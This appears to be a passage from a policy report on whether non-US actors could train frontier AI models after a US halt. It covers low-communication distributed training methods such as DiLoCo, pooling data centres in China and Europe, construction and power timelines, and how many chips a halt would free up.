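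Epoch AI's older analysis, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, is less optimistic about very large runs anywhere. It estimated that runs above 2e28 FLOP could not finish efficiently in three months with the technology of the time, because moving data within and between chips would take longer than the arithmetic. The 23-site example assumes that engineers have solved the problems inside each site. A host attempting a next-generation run would have to solve them too.

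### Training for longer between exchanges

Sites without a fast link can exchange corrections less often. The best-known way to do this comes from Google DeepMind, where Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed "distributed low-communication" training. Each round works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters.
2. Each site trains its own copy for a fixed number of ordinary steps, such as 500, without contacting the others.
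3. The sites work out how far each copy has moved from the starting point and average the results.
4. They apply the average to the shared model, with momentum, and start the next round from there.

Momentum means that each update continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. Movements that keep recurring add up, while random ones tend to cancel out. In one common form, the calculation is:

**Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)**

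**v ← μ × v + Δ**

**θ ← θ − η × (Δ + μ × v)**

θ is the shared model at the start of the round, θₘ is the copy at site m after its local steps, and M is the number of sites. v is a running total of past updates, μ sets how much of that total to keep, and η sets the size of the step. If μ is 0 and η is 1, the method just averages the copies, which works less well.

With 500 local steps, the trillion-parameter run would compute for 2.4 hours between exchanges. A 27-minute exchange over an ordinary business connection would then waste 16% of the time instead of 99%.

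Training this way differs mathematically from exchanging corrections at every step, so it could produce a worse model. In their main experiment, Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 150 million parameters on eight separate groups of chips. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 15.02. Standard training with the same data and computation reached a slightly worse 15.30. A run that made eight times as many updates, one after another, reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. When the groups exchanged updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50, perplexity rose by only 2.9%.

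Training across more sites takes more computation to reach the same result. Epoch AI calculates that eight sites need 1.5 times as much as one, based on a study of how the method scales, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025). If every further eightfold increase in sites multiplied the computation by 1.5 again, 10,000 sites would need six times as much as one. That is only a rough extrapolation, and the penalty appears to shrink as models get larger.

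### Smaller and better-timed exchanges

The original method sends less data but sends it in bursts, so the link has to be fast for a few minutes and then sits idle. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) divided the model into fragments, sent them at different times while the chips kept computing, and rounded each value to 4 bits. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the combined saving at about 100-fold compared with standard training.

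With 4-bit values, sending a trillion-parameter update over the 10-gigabit business connection would take under seven minutes. A 10-trillion-parameter update would take 67 minutes, which still fits within 2.4 hours of computing. In theory, then, two sites could train a frontier-size model over an ordinary business line without leaving their chips idle.

The harm from rounding can take time to appear. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated training over long-distance fibre. On a very small model with 22,000 parameters, 4-bit updates raised the final error by 1.8% after 40 rounds and by 86% after 640, because the copies at different sites slowly drifted apart. The penalty disappeared when the central computer applied the same rounded update that it sent to the sites. Some bits also matter far more than others. Each block of 32 values shares a number that sets their scale, and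 errors in one of every million bits of those numbers ruined a 70-million-parameter language model's training run.

In the same simulations, missing 2% of the rounds made little difference, which suggests that training can tolerate a less reliable link than telephone companies normally provide.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newest version, in which sites don't have to wait for one another. Each group of chips trains at its own pace. A central program collects fragments from whichever groups are ready, waits briefly for slower groups if there is time, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. A group that breaks down can catch up when it returns.

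In the paper's longest test, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. With eight groups and no failures, it averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 with standard training. In a simulation of the failures expected from 1.2 million chips, the eight groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a standard run that could drop broken machines and continue.

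*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, using links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The training finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with standard data exchanges between sites.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) relaxes the method further by never requiring the sites to have identical parameters. The sites keep the differences small by partly mixing their copies, mostly while they compute. The resulting models were comparable or nearly identical in quality to those trained with ordinary DiLoCo.

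The evidence is encouraging but comes from small models. The 5-billion-parameter test took about 3e22 FLOP, 1/43,000 of a current-scale run, and the largest models of 2026 have around 800 times as many parameters as the one Google trained across four regions. The method has so far worked better as models grew, so a sudden failure at frontier size seems unlikely, but a host that relied on it would be the first to try it at that size.

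### Company campuses and volunteer networks

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that low-communication methods let a large company spread a run over several of its own clusters, and also let a community train a model over the internet with nobody in overall control.

Companies are much closer to the frontier. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several buildings, which Epoch suspects were near one another. Epoch estimates that the run used 5e25 to 5e26 FLOP, between 3 and 26 times less than a current-scale run. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had pre-trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres at once, but did not say how far apart they were. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites 1,000 km apart.

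Microsoft has gone furthest in building distant data centres that can train together. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated fibre network joining the Fairwater campuses, about 1,100 km apart, so they can work on the same training job. Microsoft finished the first Wisconsin data centre in June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). Microsoft says it spread out the sites because it could not get enough land and power in one place. Its *Infinite scale* (2025) adds that the network can connect supercomputers of different generations.

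Google Cloud says it can now connect more than a million of its chips at several sites into one training cluster. Neither company has reported using distant campuses this way for a frontier run, and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at a single site in Texas.

Runs that rely on volunteers or pool hardware from many owners are far smaller. INTELLECT-1, from the start-up Prime Intellect, has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. Contributors alternated between about 38 minutes of computing and 7 minutes of exchanging updates, so the exchanges took 16% of their time. The other large projects at the end of 2025 were Pluralis Research's 8-billion-parameter model and Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from Nous Research, which runs a training network called Psyche. Epoch estimates the training compute of all three at between 6e22 and 6e23 FLOP. The top of that range is about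 1/2,200 of the compute for a current-scale run.

These projects could probably be much larger despite their slow connections. Epoch estimates that stronger compression would let INTELLECT-1's network train a model eight times larger, using 64 times as much computation, and that better timing could allow another fourfold increase in computation. The total would then be about 1.5e25 FLOP. To go much further, the organisers would need many more chips.

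At its peak speed, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, would perform about 2e25 FLOP in 100 days, 1/60 of a current-scale run. The machines that run Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, and Epoch calculates that the same money spent on AI chips would support a run of 3e27 FLOP. A network with AI chips worth as much as Bitcoin's machines could therefore match today's largest runs, but would fall far short of a next-generation one. Volunteer runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs have grown fivefold a year. Even so, Epoch doesn't expect volunteer runs to catch up this decade.

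### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

In reinforcement learning, most of the chips generate the model's attempts at a task. Each attempt needs a copy of the model and a few chips to run it, and produces only text. An attempt of 20,000 tokens takes up about 80 kilobytes. A full set of corrections for a trillion parameters is 25 million times larger.

Only the chips that update the model need fast links to one another. The chips that generate attempts just need new parameters from time to time. In the asynchronous form of the method, attempts often come from a version two to five updates old. Sending a trillion parameters at one byte each over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes 13 minutes, and the generating chips can keep using the old version during the transfer.

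Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, across several sites, with more than 800 machines contributing. The machines that generated attempts at problems used four times as much computing power as those that updated the model. The company later trained its larger INTELLECT-3 at one site, so a single cluster is still more convenient when one is available.

This division of work would suit China, whose H20s and Ascend 950DTs are relatively better at generating text than at training. A Chinese developer could put its best training chips in one cluster and use sites like Zhangbei, which probably has H20s, to produce the attempts. But it would still need to start from a large pre-trained model.

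### Pooling sites in China and Europe

China's three largest known AI sites are all in the north, within about 300 km of one another. The table shows how long some possible pools would take to finish a current-scale run at 30% utilisation. The last column applies Epoch's rule for the extra computation that DiLoCo needs. A pool with fibre fast enough to exchange corrections at every step would not need this extra computation.

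| Pool | Computing power | 8-bit arithmetic | 16-bit arithmetic | Extra with DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulanqab and Horinger | 204,000 H100e | 124 days | 248 days | 15% |
| Ulanqab, Horinger and Zhangbei | 236,000 | 107 days | 215 days | 24% |
| Five Chinese sites of 100,000 H100e | 500,000 | 51 days | 101 days | 37% |
| Europe's independent machines | 89,000–134,000 | 189–285 days | 380–570 days | 31% |

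Ulanqab and Horinger both mostly use the Ascend 910C, which would probably need 16-bit arithmetic. Ulanqab alone would take 410 days to finish the run, but the two sites together could finish in 248, just inside Epoch's nine-month limit. They would miss that limit at the 9 to 18% utilisation that Meituan's run appears to have achieved.

Five sites of 100,000 H100e each would provide more margin for such problems. China has enough chips to fill five, though Ulanqab is the only Chinese site of that size in Epoch's published estimates. A next-generation run would need 39 such sites under the baseline assumptions, more than China's whole stock of chips could fill.

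China also has a network that appears designed for this purpose. The Future Network Test Facility, which opened in December 2025, connects 40 cities with 55,000 km of optical fibre. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, which relays press reports, describes a claim that computers on the network can work together at 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. The project's director, Liu Yunjie, said that each training step for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes about 16 seconds on the network and would take over 20 seconds longer without it.

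Little can be inferred about a frontier run from these figures, because the reports do not name the model or give the number of chips. One report does allow a rough check on the network's speed. Liu's team moved 72 terabytes of telescope data in under 1.6 hours, or about 100 gigabits per second. At that speed, a link could carry 16-bit corrections for only 100 billion parameters in 16 seconds. If the model was larger, the team must have used faster links or sent less data. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, 100 gigabits per second would be far too slow if the sites exchanged data at every step, but more than enough with DiLoCo.

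The network is good evidence that China can build and manage long fibre connections with predictable delays. There is no public evidence that anyone has used it to train a large model.

European developers could gain even more from pooling, because their machines are smaller. If all other work on them stopped, the clusters of Mistral and Deutsche Telekom, together with JUPITER and Isambard-AI, could in theory finish a current-scale run in a little over six months with fast fibre, or about eight with DiLoCo. At the low estimate for Mistral's chips, the run would take more than nine months either way.

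Planned sites would make a European pool much stronger. If the EU built all five of its AI gigafactories, they would have about 1.25 million H100e. Mistral's 96 MW at Fouju and the Schwarz Group's 200 MW at Lübbenau would bring the total to 1.6 to 1.9 million. A next-generation run would then take about 205 to 245 days if fast fibre joined all seven sites. With DiLoCo it would take 300 days or more, which is too long to be worthwhile in a race. Given the gigafactories' likely opening dates, a run across these sites would be possible around 2029 at the earliest.

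### Mixed chips and borrowed time

Pooled sites will rarely have the same chips. With standard training, engineers can give slower sites less text so that all sites finish each step together. DiLoCo is more flexible because each site only has to return a set of parameters, which it can produce on any hardware.

Google's team tested this with two generations of its own chips, some of which were at least 18% slower than others. When every group waited for the slowest, the chips spent 84% of their time on useful work. Without any waiting, that rose to 100%, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting briefly for the slower groups brought the score back to 37.0 with no lost time. The model had only 2 billion parameters, and all the chips used the same Google software. Combining Nvidia and Ascend chips would be harder, because engineers would have to maintain two versions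 of the training program and keep small differences in arithmetic from building up.

A pool can also use chips that are idle for part of the day. In another of the team's experiments, four groups trained continuously and up to twelve more joined intermittently. For the same total computation, the extra groups cut the training time to 62% of what it would have been without them. With standard training, they cut it to 80%, because the run lost time whenever machines joined.

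Borrowed sites usually have their own customers, and a large exchange can slow those customers' service. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) treats each exchange as a job that a scheduler can postpone until the site is less busy. DiLoCo makes this practical because an exchange can usually wait a few minutes.

### Agreement among owners

The owners of a shared run have to trust one another. Every site that trains a full copy of the model can keep it, so a French, German and British run of this kind would give all three countries the finished model, and a security failure at any one site could leak it. A site could also damage the shared model by sending faulty updates, by accident or on purpose.

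Within China, ownership may be a bigger obstacle than distance. The chips at the three northern sites probably belong to Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance, which compete in AI. The government is developing a National Integrated Computing Network to let users draw on public and private computing power through one platform. That could help smaller users find spare chips, but a frontier run would require these companies to give up most of their largest sites for months. The government could probably order them to do it, but they would then have less computing power for their own models and customers.

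No single authority in Europe could order several sites to join one training run. The EU's joint supercomputing programme can allocate its share of time on public machines such as JUPITER, but Mistral and Deutsche Telekom would have to agree to a contract. The UK would need a separate agreement.

One owner may not be able to stop a shared run once it has started. In Google's simulations, eight groups kept training almost without interruption as individual groups failed and returned, and a group leaving for political reasons would have much the same effect. An international halt would therefore have to cover every site with enough chips to matter. A few large campuses joined by dedicated fibre would still be fairly easy to find. Epoch warns that inspectors would have much more trouble with thousands of small sites on the ordinary internet, though for now those sites can train only much smaller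 models.

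## How long a new cluster takes to build outside the United States

Linking existing sites can help with a current-scale run, but any country outside the United States would need new buildings to host a next-generation run. Builders can finish a data centre in about two years, but getting electricity to it often takes longer. In China, chips are a bigger problem than electricity.

### The steps and how they overlap

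| Step | Current duration | When it can start |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | A few months to two years (rough estimate) | At once |
| Grid connection | Under two years on France's fast track; four years on average in the US | Once the host has a site |
| Gas turbines, where the grid is too slow | Three to five years | At once |
| Large transformers | One to four years | At once |
| Building and cooling | 18 to 24 months | After permits |
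| Chips | One to two years for a large new order | At once |
| Installation and testing | Three to five months | When the building, power and chips are ready |

The wait for electricity is long in the United States too. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026), citing the property company JLL, reports that builders there finish a data centre's shell in 18 to 24 months in most places but wait four years for power on average. RTE promised the Fouju campus its first 240 MW in less than two years, while Nscale's site near London may have to wait until the 2030s. A host can therefore save more time by choosing a site that can get power sooner than by building quickly.

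Some US builders avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site, but gas turbines now have a waiting list too. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, had a backlog of 116 GW in mid-2026 and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). It makes about 20 GW a year and aims for 30 GW in 2030 (E&E News, *Data centers drive gas demand*). If it meets that target, it would clear the backlog around the end of 2030. The wait at its German competitor Siemens Energy is about three years, according to EUCI, an energy training company. The International Energy Agency calculates that a reliable on-site gas plant needs 30 to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses.

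Estimates of the wait for large transformers, which convert the grid's high voltage to one the site can use, vary widely. The average US wait was 128 weeks (about two and a half years) in mid-2025, according to a Wood Mackenzie survey cited in Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. An industry survey in the IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures* found waits of up to four years. But Patrick Tarver, a broker, told Power Magazine that he could deliver a standard unit 12 to 14 months after the buyer approved the drawings. He blames longer waits on buyers who consider only their usual suppliers, though he earns 12 to 15% on each sale and so has an interest in saying this. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* puts the wait at more than 12 months for most units and more than 24 for the largest. A host willing to buy from any competent factory could probably get its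 transformers in about two years.

Chips take a long time to arrive, mainly because memory is scarce. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027. *The IEA Weighs in*, a summary of the agency's latest report by a former US State Department official, gives a lead time of one to two years for high-end memory. Buyers in some countries also have to wait for a US export licence.

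Once the building has power, crews install the racks, connect the network and test everything under load. Epoch AI allows three months to fit out a building at Horinger with servers. For US sites, it assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation. The power system needs careful testing because, according to the IEA, an AI data centre's demand can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second. Batteries or other storage have to absorb those swings.

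Because so much of the work overlaps, the slowest chain sets the date:

**opening date = decision + the longest of (permits and building, power, chips) + installation and testing**

Suppose a developer chooses a French fast-track site in January 2027. Permits take 4 months and construction another 18, so the building is ready after 22 months. Meanwhile, the grid connection and transformers take 24 months and the chips take 18. Installation and testing then take 4 months, so the cluster opens in May 2029, 28 months after the decision. Getting the chips a year earlier would save no time, and getting power a year earlier would save only two months, because the building would still take 22.

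### How fast builders have moved

| Site | Start | First milestone | Time taken | Later growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | Spring 2024 | 100,000 H100e, September 2024 | 4 months | 200,000 in February 2025 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2025 | 278,000 H100e, October 2025 | 8 months | 1.1 million in July 2026 |
| Sines, Portugal | October 2024 | 32,000 H100e, April 2026 | 17 months | 472,000 projected for September 2027 |
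| Stargate UAE | June 2025 | Buildings for 200 MW finished, December 2026 | 18 months | 2.0 million projected for January 2028 |
| Horinger, China | October 2023 | 19,000 H100e, June 2025 | 20 months | 81,000 in August 2026 |

Build times for Horinger and Stargate UAE are measured from when crews began clearing land. For Colossus 2 and Sines, they are measured from the first date on Epoch AI's timeline, when neither site had working chips. Construction at those two sites may have begun earlier.

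The fastest of these builds is hard to copy. SpaceXAI says it built Colossus 1 in 122 days after others told it to expect 24 months, according to BOND, an investment firm. SpaceXAI used a former Electrolux factory, so it did not have to construct a building shell. Building this fast can also lead to legal trouble. SpaceXAI faces a possible $6.1 million fine over a data centre in Mississippi and a new court case over gas turbines, according to a headline carried with ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026).

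The last stage of construction can take more than a year, as it did for one building at Horinger. In February 2025, two buildings there looked almost finished from above. One was running by June. The other still needed several cooling towers, had a crane over it in March 2026 and did not start up until that May, 15 months after February 2025. Epoch AI does not explain the delay, but the builders may have been waiting for cooling equipment or chips. Buildings on the campus have taken about two years on average from the start of the shell to full operation, while a similar one at Huawei's Wuhu campus took about 18 months.

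The first two buildings in Abu Dhabi took about as long as Horinger's first but provide almost five times as much power. The directory Data Center Map lists more than 3,500 workers on the project and a launch in the third quarter of 2026. The buildings were ready for testing in December, so they are only a few months late despite the war. Khazna's site at Ajman is more than a year late.

The Nusajaya site in Malaysia grew by nearly 250,000 H100e in the 13 months to January 2026. This is the best evidence that builders outside the United States can add a whole current-scale cluster quickly. The site was already operating, and its operator had land and at least some of the power before the expansion.

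At gigawatt scale, even American builders are often late. Epoch AI found that US sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of total power. The one-year figure was SpaceXAI's plan for Colossus 2, which was due to reach 1 GW in February 2026 but took until about July, or roughly 16 months. In June, Epoch AI projected that Meta's Prometheus would have a million H100 equivalents by October 2026 and that Cedar Rapids would have 990,000 by mid-November. At the end of November, Prometheus had an estimated 770,000, and Cedar Rapids was not among the five largest sites.

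### A decision in January 2027

The table below gives rough dates for a cluster of 250,000 H100e in each region, assuming a developer decides in January 2027 to build it. The earliest dates assume the developer takes over space in a project already under way. The likely dates assume new buildings on a site the government or grid company has prepared. The late dates allow for an ordinary grid queue or a delay like Ajman's.

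| Region | Earliest | Likely | Late | Limiting step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Late 2027 | Early 2029 | 2030 | Chips |
| Gulf | Mid-2028 | Early 2029 | 2030 | Construction, with a risk of attack |
| Europe | Spring 2028 | Mid-2029 | 2032 or later | Grid connection |
| Japan, South Korea and India | 2028 | 2029 | 2031 | Grid connection and transformers |

China's earliest date depends on the planned expansion at Ulanqab, and on Huawei delivering most of a year's output of its best training chips to one customer. Europe's depends on Fouju, where the first power is due at the end of 2027 and other companies have already reserved space. In the Gulf, a developer might start a run in 2027 if it could take over the first phase of Stargate UAE from OpenAI, but that would not be a new cluster.

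The most lenient target for a next-generation run is a cluster of about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, enough to finish 2e28 FLOP in nine months. With the chips Epoch expects in 2028, a cluster that size would need about 650 MW of IT power.

| Region | Earliest | Likely | Late | Limiting step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf | Mid-2028 | 2029 | 2031 or later | Starting many buildings at once |
| China | 2029 | 2031 | After 2032 | Chips |
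| Japan, South Korea and India | 2029 | 2030–2031 | Mid-2030s | Power, money and existing tenants |
| Europe | Early 2030 | 2031–2032 | Mid-2030s | Grid connection |

The Gulf comes first because Stargate UAE already has a site, a tenant and crews preparing for the next phase. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, eight more 100 MW buildings would start in December 2025 and finish by the third quarter of 2027. That work is starting about a year late, so on the same schedule it would finish around the third quarter of 2028. Chip supply could also limit the site. Epoch AI cites reported agreements that would let G42 or Oracle buy 100,000 of the best Nvidia chips a year, enough for one current-scale cluster. The newer US rule for the UAE sets no such limit, but Nvidia would still need enough chips to fill the orders.

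China's date depends on putting most of two years' chip output at one site, which would need about 3 GW of power at Horinger's efficiency. Fouju should have 700 MW of grid power before the end of 2029, and it would need chips about a fifth more efficient than those Epoch expects in 2028.

National generating capacity would not prevent Japan, France or the UK from hosting a cluster, but getting enough power to one site would be hard. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 GW of AI data centres would equal about 25% of generating capacity in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in the UK. The larger number of chips needed for a 100-day run would draw about 2.3 GW with cooling, which by the same figures is 2% of Japan's capacity, 4% of France's and 7% of the UK's.

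All these dates are for the start of the run. A nine-month run that began in Abu Dhabi in August 2028 would finish in May 2029.

### The record moves while a site is being built

A developer that plans a cluster for a run the size of today's largest will probably open it after the leaders have moved to larger runs. If the record for a single site keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow 16-fold during the 28 months of the French example. Epoch's projections for individual sites rise more slowly, reaching 3.7 million H100e at Hyperion in January 2028, when the trend would give more than 5 million. Even so, a cluster of 250,000 H100e that opened in May 2029 would be only 7% of Hyperion's projected size.

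A developer can offset some of the build time by choosing its chips late. A building with 210 MW of IT power can run about 250,000 H100e with today's chips, but about 460,000 with the ones Epoch expects in 2028. Designers have to plan for the later chips from the start, because a hall built for today's racks may be unable to power or cool the next ones. The IEA expects the power density of AI servers to rise fourfold between 2025 and 2027.

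If all the leading US labs stopped, the largest training run would stay the same size until someone else exceeded it. A cluster planned in January 2027 could still be large enough to match the largest completed run when it opened in 2029. The halt would also leave many chips unused.

### What a US stop would free up

Chipmakers produce far more chips than one run needs. Nvidia is expected to produce 23 million H100e in 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Four days of that output would fill a current-scale cluster, and two months would fill a next-generation one. Google's TPU chips, which Broadcom helps produce, added 2 million H100e in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. These would be harder to redirect because Google controls much of the software. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year.

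A halt would free only part of Nvidia's output. In estimating the rental market, King set aside about a quarter of the world's chips for US frontier labs. If the labs take the same share of Nvidia's output and use half of it for research and training, a halt would free about 3 million H100e a year, enough for a dozen current-scale clusters or three-quarters of a next-generation one. An upper limit is about 8 million a year, if US sites take 72% of Nvidia's output and use half of it for training.

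The labs might not release even that much. Most AI energy use has already shifted from training to serving users, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, and the labs could use their new chips for that too. A halt on training would free many more chips if the labs were already close to meeting demand from users.

A follower would then need a site for the chips. At the efficiency of today's Blackwells, 3 million H100 equivalents need about 2.5 GW of IT power. The clearest case of a foreign site ready for chips is the first phase of Stargate UAE, which provides less than a twelfth of that.

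Few followers could pay for a very large cluster. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate UAE will cost $7.6 billion for the first phase and $37.9 billion for the full gigawatt. MGX's $49 billion fund is nominally large enough to cover the full project, and the largest Chinese internet companies spend enough to build something similar over a year or two. Mistral's latest €3 billion would cover less than half of the first phase. A halt would probably lower chip prices, but the buildings and power equipment would cost about the same.

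Turbines would be less useful to a follower than chips. ServerNews reports that about 20% of GE Vernova's gas equipment customers are data centre operators, and that the company expects to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of 2026. If data centre operators also account for 20% of that capacity, cancelling all their orders would free 26 GW, or a little over a year of production. A buyer now waiting until 2031 would then get its turbines in about 2030.

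Other customers would want those places in the queue too. Christian Bruch, Siemens Energy's chief executive, said demand from data centres and the US had led many other buyers to postpone decisions, according to EUCI. Siemens Energy estimates demand from customers other than data centres at 70 to 80 GW a year, out of a world gas turbine market of 110 to 120 GW, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026).

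Large turbines also have to match the frequency of the grid. The United States, South Korea and Saudi Arabia use 60 hertz, while Europe, China and the UAE use 50, so most large turbines ordered for Texas could not be used in France or Abu Dhabi. Large transformers have a similar problem because manufacturers design them for a particular frequency and voltage.

Engineers who have built and tested clusters of 100,000 chips could move to a foreign project and shorten its last few months, when teams without that experience lose time. They could do little about a four-year wait for a substation.

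### Whether a follower would save time

A US stop would shorten the wait for chips, but that wait isn't what delays most followers. In the French example, the chips take 18 months and the power takes 24, so getting chips immediately wouldn't change the opening date. The gain would be greatest at sites that already have power and a building. If G42 or another approved buyer had an empty hall in Abu Dhabi, Nvidia could fill it in months instead of a year or more. Followers could also save time by leasing buildings outside the United States that US companies no longer wanted.

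Falling demand could cancel those gains. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects another 75% rise in 2026. It says data centre investment has outgrown what companies can pay for themselves, so the pace of building depends on sentiment in the financial markets. Investors who had just seen the leading labs stop might decide that AI was a bad investment, or expect other governments to stop their developers next. Nscale, Mistral and Humain all need outside money, and a hesitant lender could delay them by more time than cheap chips would save. State-funded projects in the Gulf and China would suffer less. Some of their suppliers might cut production, but the chips already made would still be for sale.

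US export rules could have a larger effect, and they would depend on how the stop came about. A voluntary stop would leave the rules as they are, so buyers in France, Japan and South Korea would still not need a licence. If Congress or the president had ordered the stop to prevent dangerous training runs, officials would have little reason to allow exports of the same chips to foreign developers.

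China would gain the most from redirected chips because its main constraint is a shortage of them. McGuire warned that 3 million H200s would let China build some of the largest AI data centres in the world. They would provide about three-quarters of the computing power that the baseline assumptions specify for a next-generation run, so the run would take about 130 days. The chips would need about 4.5 GW of IT power, which China could plausibly build in two to three years. A Chinese host might then start a next-generation run in 2029 or 2030, instead of about 2031. Washington would have to license far more chips, and Beijing would have to let them in. A US government that had just stopped its own labs would be unlikely to agree.
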